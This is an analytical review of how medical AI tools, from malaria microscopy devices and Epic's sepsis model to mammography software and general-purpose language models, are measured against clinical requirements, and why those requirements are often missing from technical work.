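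Addae and colleagues report the best results so far. miLab outperformed even the final microscopy readings, which included an expert's decisions on disputed slides and had a sensitivity of 86%. Their claim that it can detect 9 parasites per microlitre is much weaker, because that was only the lowest density it reported in any patient. It can't reliably detect infections at that density, since a sample of 0.04 microlitres would contain no parasites about 70% of the time. The device also missed an infection that microscopists put at 12,760 parasites per microlitre, and the small sample can't explain that miss.

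Its counts in the same study averaged about a quarter of the microscopists'. The paper calls this clinically acceptable, based on a margin of roughly fourfold in either direction taken from a comparison of HIV tests. WHO's margin for malaria is 25%, and only about one count in ten would have met it if the differences followed a bell curve. A constant ratio between the two counts would not affect the calculation of a half-life, but the ratio varied widely from patient to patient, and the study did not follow patients through treatment.

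#### How much expertise does miLab save?

miLab's makers want it to replace scarce experts. In Sudan, it needed a person to look at the suspected parasites before its specificity was acceptable. The same operators who ran the machine did this after online training, so the help need not come from a senior microscopist.

The dependence was greater in Spain. miLab marked 63 of 400 samples as needing review, and an expert microscopist decided those results. It gave an error or an incomplete result on another 50. Martín-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that miLab matched ordinary microscopy "without the need for expert microscopists", which their own procedure contradicts. They also left the 50 failures out of the accuracy figures, although PCR had found parasites in 44 of them. Counting these 44 as missed infections lowers miLab's sensitivity from 63% to 54%. A laboratory would presumably test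 such samples another way, but it would need the staff to do so.

Identification of malaria species remains weak. In Ethiopia, miLab correctly identified only five of 18 mixed infections, although local microscopists did no better. In Spain, it misclassified several ovale and malariae infections as falciparum or vivax, the only species it reports.

*Diagnosis of Plasmodium infections using artificial intelligence techniques versus standard microscopy* reports that miLab had 100% sensitivity and specificity on 408 samples in another laboratory. This result adds little because only 11 of the samples were infected, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 72%. A pathologist confirmed two of the 11 infections only by rechecking the slides after miLab had flagged them.

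#### The competing test

For many clinics, the alternative to miLab is a cheap rapid test, which detects parasite proteins in a drop of blood without a microscope. In the larger Ghanaian study, a new rapid test found 84% of falciparum infections above 20 parasites per microlitre, while miLab found 75%. The rapid test also had slightly higher specificity. A clinic there would have little reason to buy miLab for diagnosis alone.

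In Ethiopia, by contrast, about a third of the falciparum infections tested lacked the gene for the protein that the most common rapid tests detect. miLab found 51 of 52 such infections, and local microscopists found 37. The case for miLab is therefore strongest where parasites without the gene are common, which a comparison with microscopy alone would not have shown.

### Remoscope: no slide at all

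Remoscope, a prototype from the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub in San Francisco, does not need staining. Blood flows through a very thin chamber while a camera photographs the cells, and a small computer looks for infected ones. The prototype costs about $2,000, and a test costs about $1 and takes up to 12 minutes. Lebel, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Remoscope*, tested it on 601 clinic visits in eastern Uganda and report a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 96% and a limit of detection of 95.1 parasites per microlitre.

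The researchers define that limit differently from the clinical requirement of 100, so a limit below 100 does not show that the device meets the requirement. They set it at the mean reading from uninfected samples plus three standard deviations, which is the cut-off T in the earlier malaria formulas, not the limit of detection L. A patient whose true density is exactly at the cut-off will have a reading below it about half the time. The device found 83% of all infections above 95 parasites per microlitre, and microscopists found 90%. Those infections include very dense ones, so the device must find a smaller share of the infections near the limit.

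The figures are probably optimistic for other reasons too. The researchers discarded runs with bubbles, debris, stuck cells or poor focus, as well as the 5% with the fewest cells. They chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same patients. They also trained the software on some images from the Ugandan study. They left those images out of the test, but apparently not other images from the same patients, which allows a milder form of the data leakage found in other malaria studies.

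Lebel and colleagues argue that Remoscope already exceeds average care, because microscopists in ordinary clinics have less than a 30% chance of detecting malaria at 100 parasites per microlitre. Average care is a reasonable standard for a clinic without a good microscopist, but the comparison would be more convincing if the study had included such clinics. Its own microscopists were experts who read each slide twice. The team expects undiluted blood to improve the detection limit tenfold, but has so far shown this mainly with laboratory samples.

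### Which malaria requirements do the devices meet?

| Requirement | EasyScan GO | miLab | Remoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 95% of infections at 100 parasites per microlitre | No: 57% found below 200 | Not shown | Not shown: 83% found at all densities above 95 |
| Specificity of 90% | Almost in London, not across 11 countries | In Ghana and Spain; not in Ethiopia, nor in Sudan without an operator | Yes, in one study with failed runs removed |
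| Identify the species | Separates falciparum from the rest | Often wrong on mixed and rarer infections | Falciparum only |
| Half of counts within 25% | On reference slides only | Not shown; counts average 12–73% too low | Not shown |

Devices can now achieve adequate specificity in some places, and the time per patient has fallen to a level a clinic could accept. No device has been shown to detect light infections reliably in the field, or to count parasites accurately enough to monitor drug resistance. These gaps are mostly technical. The developers of EasyScan GO knew the clinical targets and measured against them, and stricter targets would not have made the slides cleaner.

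### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had specialist-level accuracy on stored images, with sensitivity and specificity around 90% or better, before Thai clinics began using it. It was meant to give patients an answer within minutes, whereas nurses had previously sent photographs to an eye specialist and some patients waited up to ten weeks.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. Most clinics had no room that nurses could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the images came out dim. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a lost day's work. Nurses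 resented this when they could see nothing wrong in the image, and some discouraged patients from taking part.

Slow connections caused further delays. An image could take 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and a two-hour internet failure halved the number of patients one clinic screened that day.

The requirements left out the share of patients who get a usable result, the lighting and the time per patient. Raising the required sensitivity would have fixed none of these problems. Rejecting a doubtful image also has drawbacks, as calling it positive does, because both send the patient to a specialist. In response, the team changed the workflow so that a specialist reviewed rejected images before anyone told the patient to travel.

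Later results were better. In a Thai trial of more than 7,600 patients (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), the system had a sensitivity of 91% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the specialists who read the same images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% for severe disease in a sample from more than 600,000 people screened in routine use. Accuracy on readable images therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle, but unusable images still matter, as researchers found with IDx-DR in 2026.

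### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. An alert is useful only if it identifies a case that doctors have not already recognised.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

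| | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis cases the model caught | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Caught cases that doctors had not treated promptly | 183 (7% of all sepsis cases) |

About one alert in eight was correct, which some hospitals might tolerate. But the model gave doctors new information about only 183 patients, or one patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

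The model was built to the wrong requirement. Epic's developers had defined sepsis partly by billing codes and by when doctors intervened, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. It could therefore score well by recognising patients doctors were already treating. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the model performed close to chance when they used only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A developer who had started from the alert's purpose would have measured accuracy before treatment and counted the alerts for each case that doctors had not yet recognised. Differences between hospitals may also have lowered the AUC, and retraining on local data could reduce that part of the gap.

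Epic released a revised model in 2022 that used a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own records. Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required makers of certified record systems to give hospitals information on how they developed and tested such models, though at the end of that year the health department proposed dropping the requirement. This information would let a hospital see what a model had learned to predict, but the hospital would still have to test whether the model's alerts came early enough.

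### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which takes a lot of scarce specialist time. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women tested whether software could reduce that work without missing more cancers. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists still decided whom to call back.

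The trial's main endpoint was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include the cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. The number of cancers found at screening would have been a poor main endpoint because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those exposes women to treatment they don't need. The researchers decided in advance that the new method would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers.

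Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method passed the limit of 20% more. In interim results from 2023, it had also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

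Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It was higher in the software group mostly because screening found 76 more cancers in that group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers were probably dangerous ones caught early, and others may have been harmless. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish them, because cancers caught early ought to be missing from the next round. The trial did not measure deaths.

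Its conditions were also favourable. The software read standard X-rays from an established programme, and experienced radiologists made the final decisions. The same software might not achieve the same result in a country without such radiologists.

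## Why are use-case requirements often missing from technical work?

Before the Swedish breast-screening trial began, its researchers decided how large an increase in interval cancers would count as failure. Technical papers on medical models rarely set a limit like this. Critics blame publishing habits, unread documents, unsuitable public data, a lack of clinical partners, and requirements that are vague or don't exist. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and some is only the testimony of experienced researchers.

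### An old complaint

In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were measuring percentage accuracy on a standard collection of data sets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) found a similar problem in a survey of 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Of the 148 papers that included experiments, 55 used the same collection, and only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

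That collection includes data sets on irises and mushrooms. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99%. Papers often averaged accuracy over many such data sets, as if a percentage point mattered equally in each.

Wagstaff blamed incentives. Reviewers wanted a new algorithm or theoretical analysis, so researchers got little credit for choosing a useful problem or persuading anyone to use the result.

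Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) make the same criticism of research on medical images in *Machine learning for medical imaging*. They cite a review of 62 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19, none of which produced a model with potential for clinical use. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), which Wagstaff co-authored, finds that many of the 2012 criticisms still hold.

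### The publication loop

*Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* describes how researchers' choice of measures reinforces itself. They pick measures that are customary and convenient, that earlier papers used, that let them claim to have beaten the previous best method, and that reviewers will accept. Each published paper then becomes a precedent for the next.

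The best figures on this come from *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), which examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Some of the papers were about classifying images, and others were about segmentation, which means tracing the outlines of organs or tumours.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
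|---|---|---|
| Papers | 126 | 221 |
| Most common measure | Accuracy (72% of papers) | Dice score, the overlap between two outlines (95%) |
| Median lead over the next-best method | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median size of the test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers that tested whether the lead was statistically significant | 13% | 10% |
| Papers with more than a 5% probability that the new method was no better | 86% | 53% |

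More than 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods. In a test set of 500 images, a lead of 0.01 in accuracy amounts to five images. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that showing such a small lead convincingly would take at least eight times as many images. Their calculations depend on how often two models are right about the same images. The papers didn't report this, so the researchers estimated it from other data. The conclusion held when they varied the estimate.

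These figures fit the parts of the loop that concern custom and the race for a new best score, but they can't establish that reviewers are responsible. MICCAI accepted 730 of more than 2,300 submissions that year, and the study covered only accepted papers, so it can't show whether papers with clinical measures were more likely to be rejected.

The evidence that reviewers contribute to the problem comes from researchers' own accounts. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, list criticisms that they say will be familiar to anyone who has submitted applied work to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers ask for results on standard benchmarks (shared data sets for comparing methods) even when these don't suit the problem. They dismiss whole fields, including health care, as niche. If a simple method works well, they may call it too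 simple or assume somebody must have thought of it already. Rolnick and colleagues don't count how often this happens or compare acceptance rates. But they work in many fields, and their account agrees with Wagstaff's, so it probably reflects more than the grievances of a few rejected authors.

Trying to get the best score may not even produce a better score. Varoquaux and Cheplygina analyzed eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Each contest had two test sets, one for a public ranking and one for the final result. In five contests, the winner's lead over a model at the edge of the top 10% was smaller than the typical variation in a model's score between the two sets. In a sixth, scores dropped between the public and final tests by more than the winner's lead. Only two contests had a winner clearly better than the model at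 the edge of the top 10%.

### Requirements that developers don't come across

A developer who searches the machine-learning literature on malaria will mostly find other machine-learning papers. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning point out that the clinical requirements are in documents from WHO, health ministries and research networks, which few of those papers cite. For example, Peru's quality-control rules for malaria laboratories imply a standard of performance, though they weren't written for developers. The three researchers recommend a list of such documents but don't measure how many teams have missed them.

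This explanation seems true but incomplete. WHO puts its manuals online, so a developer who knew they existed could read the relevant pages in a day. If reviewers routinely asked for a clinical target, developers would soon learn where to look. A developer who finds the right document can still misuse it. Wilm and colleagues cited WHO's standard for microscopists but applied a requirement for patients to single blood cells.

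### What public data sets leave out

Medical data are expensive to collect and label, and hospitals are reluctant to share them, so many researchers rely on public datasets. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that this narrows the questions researchers ask. Research on hospital records concentrates on a few problems, such as predicting deaths and lengths of stay, while problems like maternal mortality get much less attention.

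Varoquaux and Cheplygina found a sign of this effect in publication counts. In general cancer research, the shares of papers on lung and breast imaging stayed fairly constant. In AI research, the share on lung imaging jumped in 2016, around the time Kaggle ran contests with lung scans. They knew of only one comparable contest for mammograms. They suspect that the contests caused the jump, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

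One of the most widely used public datasets in malaria research consists of images of single red cells, already cropped from thin-film photographs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) used it to compare four neural networks of very different sizes, to find out whether small networks, which run on cheap hardware, do as well as large ones. The accuracies ranged from 95.8% to 96.3%, with no statistically significant difference between the networks.

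The paper also reports sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values, which it calls "clinical relevance metrics". All are calculated per cell, on data in which half the cells were infected. The network with the highest specificity, 96.5%, also had a positive predictive value of 96.5%. At 100 parasites per microlitre, where one red cell in 50,000 is infected, the same network would flag about 1,750 healthy cells for every infected one, and its positive predictive value would be under 0.1%.

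The data set also affects the paper's main question, which is about efficiency. The fastest network took 14 milliseconds per cell on an ordinary processor. Reading the 250,000 red cells needed at that density, one at a time, would take it an hour, and the largest network would take 20 hours. Processing cells in batches would reduce these times, but a developer who sees only single cells has no reason to calculate them.

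Kanamugire and Djoumessi acknowledge many of the limits. Their images show one species and come from one institution, with standardised staining. A real system would first have to find the cells on a slide. The data include no information about the patients or how each image was made, so the researchers couldn't check whether accuracy varied between groups. They describe their advice on deployment as "technically motivated hypotheses rather than clinically validated guidelines", and call for tests on slides from African clinics. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they say the findings support using the small networks for diagnosis where resources are scarce. They don't mention parasite density or the artificial balance between infected and healthy cells when discussing the limits, though these matter most for the clinical claim.

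Some patient-level work is possible with data sets like this, since Al Kafi and colleagues used cell images to diagnose 200 people. But the infections in this set are so dense that nobody can learn from the images how a model would do on light infections. The data therefore explain why papers don't report a limit of detection, but not why so many ignore patients altogether.

### Missing clinical partners

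Another explanation is that developers have nobody to tell them what a clinic needs. For *Deploying clinical machine learning?* (2021), Lu, Chang and colleagues interviewed people who had built commercial tools for stroke care, emergency medicine and radiology. They concluded that researchers often overlook the clinical context. They also concluded that every project needs a "clinical champion", preferably a practising specialist, who keeps checking that the tool is useful and promotes it inside the hospital. They advise choosing measures to fit the use, and their examples include sepsis alerts, for which Epic's developers chose the wrong target.

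The advice is sensible, but the survey is old and had only seven participants, all from one centre shared by two Boston hospitals. Lu and colleagues credit three participants with the point about the clinical champion and one with the point about the choice of measures. All seven had experience of bringing products to clinics, so the survey includes no comparison with teams that lacked a clinical partner.

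Wagstaff describes engineers who worked with doctors on a system to detect when a baby is short of oxygen during labour. They reported that it caught half of the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%, which they considered acceptable. A data set of labelled heart-rate traces doesn't show how early doctors need a warning, so someone who delivers babies has to supply that part of the measure.

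More recent work suggests that it matters whom a team consults. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) describes projects in which people far from the point of care set the prediction target early. For example, a manager may choose a target that serves long-term savings, although the staff who will use the tool need help with an immediate decision. Such a project has the wrong requirement even though it has a partner in the health service. *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease*, an interview study about a tool for detecting narrowed arteries, recommends placing the technical experts among the clinical and operational staff who lead the project.

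None of these studies counts the teams that work without a clinician or compares what those teams build with what others build. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning call expert advice the key ingredient in whatever success they have had, and their group relied on an advisory panel throughout. But good advice alone isn't enough, since their software missed its specificity target in the 11-country trial.

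### Requirements that don't exist or are too vague

For many uses, developers won't find a requirement. *Target product profiles for digital health technologies including those with artificial intelligence* (Macdonald, Hogg and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for profiles of digital health products, from patient apps to diagnostic software. The search found 14, eight of them from a single tuberculosis project in 2016. Twelve concerned infectious diseases, and all 14 were explicitly or implicitly meant for poorer countries or for global health. Only one was for an AI device, a system that looks for intestinal worms in microscope images. That profile was adapted from an existing WHO profile that applied to any technology, and industry alone paid for the work.

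The profiles listed 248 different features between them, but many left out basic parts of a use-case.

| What the profile specifies | Profiles, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 14 |
| Intended user | 13 |
| Cost | 11 |
| Diagnostic performance | 8 |
| Setting | 5 |
| Target population | 4 |
| Position in the care pathway | 3 |
| Monitoring | 2 |
| Environmental impact | 0 |

Some of the gaps are harmless. Five of the products were background systems, such as one for reporting tuberculosis cases to the authorities, and don't need a sensitivity requirement. Failing to specify the population is harder to excuse. Most of the profiles also didn't list who had helped to draft them, so a developer can't judge whose needs they represent.

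The review probably overstates the shortage, because its searches date from mid-2023 and covered only profiles for digital products. WHO's 2025 profiles for tuberculosis screening, which also cover X-ray software, were published too late to be included. Still, a developer working on hip fractures in a wealthy country, for example, would have found no relevant profile in the review.

Manufacturers also often fail to specify the use. To sell a medical device in the European Union, they must state its intended use. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) collected these statements for 139 AI products and checked each for six items drawn from international standards.

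| Item | Products whose statement includes it |
|---|---|
| How the product works | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Medical condition | 89 (64%) |
| Intended user | 81 (58%) |
| Patient population | 29 (21%) |
| Setting | 24 (17%) |

Only seven statements had all six items. One described its product only as software "for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". Thirteen statements contained contradictions. For example, one chest X-ray product listed suspected findings and marked their locations, but its maker said it was not a diagnostic device and should not help determine a patient's care.

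The statements came from manufacturers in 2022, and those for another 46 products never arrived. Fuller descriptions may exist in confidential files. Most of the products had approval under older EU rules, but the newer rules had not solved the problem. Of the statements for the 32 products approved under the newer rules, 10 named the patient population and six named the setting. The UK's regulator has called vague statements of purpose a "common issue" and published guidance on writing better ones.

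Companies selling software don't have to please conference reviewers, so the publication loop can't explain these omissions. Companies probably prefer broad statements because they leave more hospitals as potential customers, though van Leeuwen and colleagues did not investigate motives. Whatever the reason, nobody can derive a minimum accuracy for a product without knowing which patients it is for.

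### The case for leaving requirements out

Some research has good reason to ignore clinical targets. A new way of training neural networks may eventually help thousands of medical models, even if it isn't ready for use in any clinic. Rolnick and colleagues want more respect for applied work, but they agree that general research on methods contributes a lot. Balagopalan and colleagues accept using health data to advance machine learning, as long as nobody confuses this with solving a health problem. Even the malaria developers ask only that a team know the clinical standard and report how far it is from meeting it. The value of general research is a strong argument against requiring every paper to meet a clinical target, but few critics propose such a rule.

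Shared benchmarks have also contributed to progress. Large public collections of labelled photographs helped computers learn to recognise everyday objects. In medicine, the best-known example is MIMIC, an open collection of hospital records. Balagopalan and colleagues report that one version has more than 5,500 citations, and they credit it with letting many groups compete and build on each other's work. Citations measure research activity, not benefit to patients. Studies of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease offer better evidence of progress. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compiled 478 of them and found that, among those with many patients, the later ones were more accurate.

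A benchmark can also be built around a clinical task. Rolnick and colleagues mention iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that grew out of a biodiversity problem and is now a popular test for learning about rare categories. For malaria, a public set of complete slide images, with the same low parasite densities as the slides in WHO's examination, would let researchers compete as they do now, but on the task clinics need done. The set would need funding, and lightly infected slides are hard to collect.

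One objection to fixed requirements is that they can preserve the faults of current practice. Many medical models learn to reproduce a doctor's decision, such as the label a radiologist gave an X-ray. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that this limits models to doctors' current performance and passes on doctors' biases. They prefer targets such as survival or the patient's own experience. In their main example, researchers trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported instead of how much arthritis a radiologist saw. Balagopalan and colleagues say this removed racial disparities present in the usual assessments. A requirement that models agree with radiologists would have ruled out that model.

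Wagstaff makes the opposite objection, that matching human experts can be too high a bar. If a child falls ill in a remote place, the neighbour who runs to fetch the doctor only has to be fast enough for the doctor to arrive in time, not as fast as an Olympic athlete. Both objections are about requirements copied from current practice. They are much weaker against a requirement derived from patient outcomes, which could be set above or below what doctors achieve today.

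### Do the proposed remedies change practice?

Reviewers could break the loop by judging papers against clinical requirements. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning ask them to accept a well-founded new measure even when it makes comparison with older papers harder. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that each applied paper have some reviewers who know the field of application. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers*, published in 2025 by a committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, covers study design, data preparation and model training. These proposals are reasonable, but none comes with evidence that papers improved as a result.

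The evidence for putting experts on the team is also thin, consisting mainly of the interviews and personal experience described above. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 29 researchers named the choice of adequate measures as one of seven main challenges for trustworthy medical AI. They recommend more research on how research is done, which could in principle test these remedies. The workshop included no patients or carers.

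Researchers have more closely studied reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should contain. TRIPOD+AI, from April 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. STARD-AI, from 2025, extends the STARD guideline for accuracy studies. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI adds items on where the data came from, who labelled them, how the model performed on outside data, and fairness.

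*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared abstracts about orthopaedic AI models from the 18 months before and after TRIPOD+AI appeared.

| Reported in the abstract | Before (214 studies) | After (308 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| A performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Number of participants | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Number of people with the outcome | 36.0% | 44.5% |
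| Confidence intervals or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant, and no abstract in either period met all the criteria. One person did all the scoring, and the full papers may have been better than their abstracts. Many of the later studies must also have been under way before the guideline existed, so 18 months may be too short to judge its effect. But older guidelines give little reason to expect quick improvement. Singh cites evidence that compliance with PRISMA, the guideline for systematic reviews, was still incomplete seven years after publication. In *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases*, a review of studies on cancer that has spread to the bones, only 20 of 55 studies followed the original TRIPOD guideline from 2015.

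Requiring authors to submit a completed checklist seems to work better. Singh points to earlier research, including a before-and-after study at a surgical journal, in which reporting improved when editors did this. The bone-cancer review notes that journals don't currently require a completed TRIPOD checklist, and recommends that they build such guidelines into peer review. STARD-AI may face more resistance than its predecessor. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the additional items have made it long, which could put authors off.

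A study can fully comply with a reporting guideline and still not test the right thing. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* says it follows the core principles of STARD-AI. It used 25 patients with each of two types of liver cancer. If a model classified all 25 patients of one type correctly, its true sensitivity for that type could still be as low as about 86%. Because the groups were equal, the predictive values would apply only to a clinic that saw the two cancers equally often. A reader can spot both problems because the study reports its numbers clearly, which is what a reporting guideline is for. But the guideline doesn't specify how accurate the test has to be before a doctor should rely on it.

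Authors also find some items much easier to satisfy than others. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* checked trials against CONSORT-AI, the equivalent guideline for randomised trials. Of these trials, 98.65% stated the intended use in the title or abstract, but only 36.5% fully reported an analysis of the system's errors and 33.8% fully described how people and the system worked together. None explained how the researchers had dealt with poor-quality input, the problem that led Google's eye-screening system to reject a fifth of the images in Thai clinics.

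## How can requirements be set for general-purpose language models?

Deriving a minimum accuracy requires specifying one group of patients, one action and the harm done by each kind of error. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, aren't built for one group or action, so the harm from their errors depends on how they are used. Someone at home may ask a model whether their chest pain can wait until Monday, and a wrong answer could keep a person with a heart attack away from hospital. A doctor may use the same model to draft a clinic note, where a mistake does harm only if the doctor signs the note without noticing it.

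The model's output is also text rather than a score, so there is usually no cut-off to adjust. Sensitivity and specificity are undefined until someone decides which answers count as positive. That is easy if the model sorts messages into urgent and not urgent, but much harder if it advises on drug treatment, because an answer can be accurate and still leave out an important warning.

Requirements can apply to a specific job instead of to the model. A clinic that wants to use a model to sort its messages can specify the patients, the action and the errors, as it would for any other test. This approach doesn't cover people who use the model at home, because nobody planned that use.

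### What exam scores leave out

Researchers have often tested medical language models on multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, and the best models score over 90% on the US exam. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) tested Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma, which are smaller models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The largest MedGemma has a reported score of 87.7% on MedQA, a widely used exam question set. But on 655 questions from Israel's 2022 specialist exams, none of the models reached the 65% pass mark in any set-up. The median doctor scored 70–80%, depending on the specialty. One likely reason for the gap between the models' scores on the two tests is that MedQA is more similar to their training data.

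Larger models might well pass the Israeli exam, but doctors write exam questions as tidy cases that include the relevant facts, which is not how patients write.

Basu and colleagues measured the difference this can make. They collected 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard, such as an overdose or a complication of pregnancy. The researchers also used 41 cases written by physicians. They instructed three general-purpose models to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. In a second version, called retrieval, they also gave each model eight similar messages that physicians had already labelled.

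| Share of hazards found | Scripted cases | Scripted, with retrieval | Real messages | Real, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 100% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 100% | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 74.1% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

A developer who had only the scripted cases would have added retrieval and expected two of the models to catch every hazard. On real messages, retrieval made those two models miss more hazards, although they also raised fewer false alarms.

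The real messages used simpler language and far more slang, which may explain some of the drop. I doubt slang explains all of it, because even simple models trained on messages from the same service did little better than chance. The highest AUC among the tools that produced a score was 0.61. Yet the physicians agreed closely about which messages were hazardous. Perhaps they shared an idea of "hazard" that the models had not learned. The models also saw only one message at a time and could not ask follow-up questions, as a nurse would.

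Scripted cases can expose failures too. Basu and colleagues cite a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave a consumer chatbot 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

### Grading answers to doctors' real questions

One way to make a test more like a particular job is to use questions people ask while doing that job. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions, with three general-purpose models on 620 questions that American physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A group of 149 physicians judged pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them.

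The main result for each system was its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also came first on source quality, completeness and how easily a doctor could check the answer. It had some advantages, since the questions came from its own users and the company ran the survey, although outside researchers agreed the plan and did the analysis. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the grading. Length also mattered, as every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which a doctor between patients might prefer.

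In an earlier study, by contrast, general-purpose tools beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Its questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT, and 12 physicians at one institution graded the answers. To explain the conflict, Feng and colleagues suggest that a tool built for one setting may do best there and lose its lead elsewhere. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their data are slight evidence against it, because OpenEvidence also came first on questions from HealthBench, a broad public benchmark, though its lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points.

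The bigger limitation for setting a requirement is that a win difference only ranks the four systems and doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough for the job. To set a minimum, graders would have to mark each answer for errors that could harm a patient, and somebody would then have to decide how many such errors are tolerable.

Physicians are expensive, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians' (−0.2 on average). A developer could therefore meet a requirement by choosing a grader that favours its system.

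### Outcomes, and the steps along the way

Both of these studies treat physicians' opinions as the correct answer. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object to this practice in *Position*, arguing that developers train and test medical AI on opinions, publications and guidelines, and neglect what happened to patients after treatment. Of the general medical models they surveyed, the only major group trained on treatments together with their results was small models that read coded health records instead of language. They compare this neglect with medicine before the 1990s, when trials too often measured a substance in the blood instead of outcomes such as deaths from heart disease.

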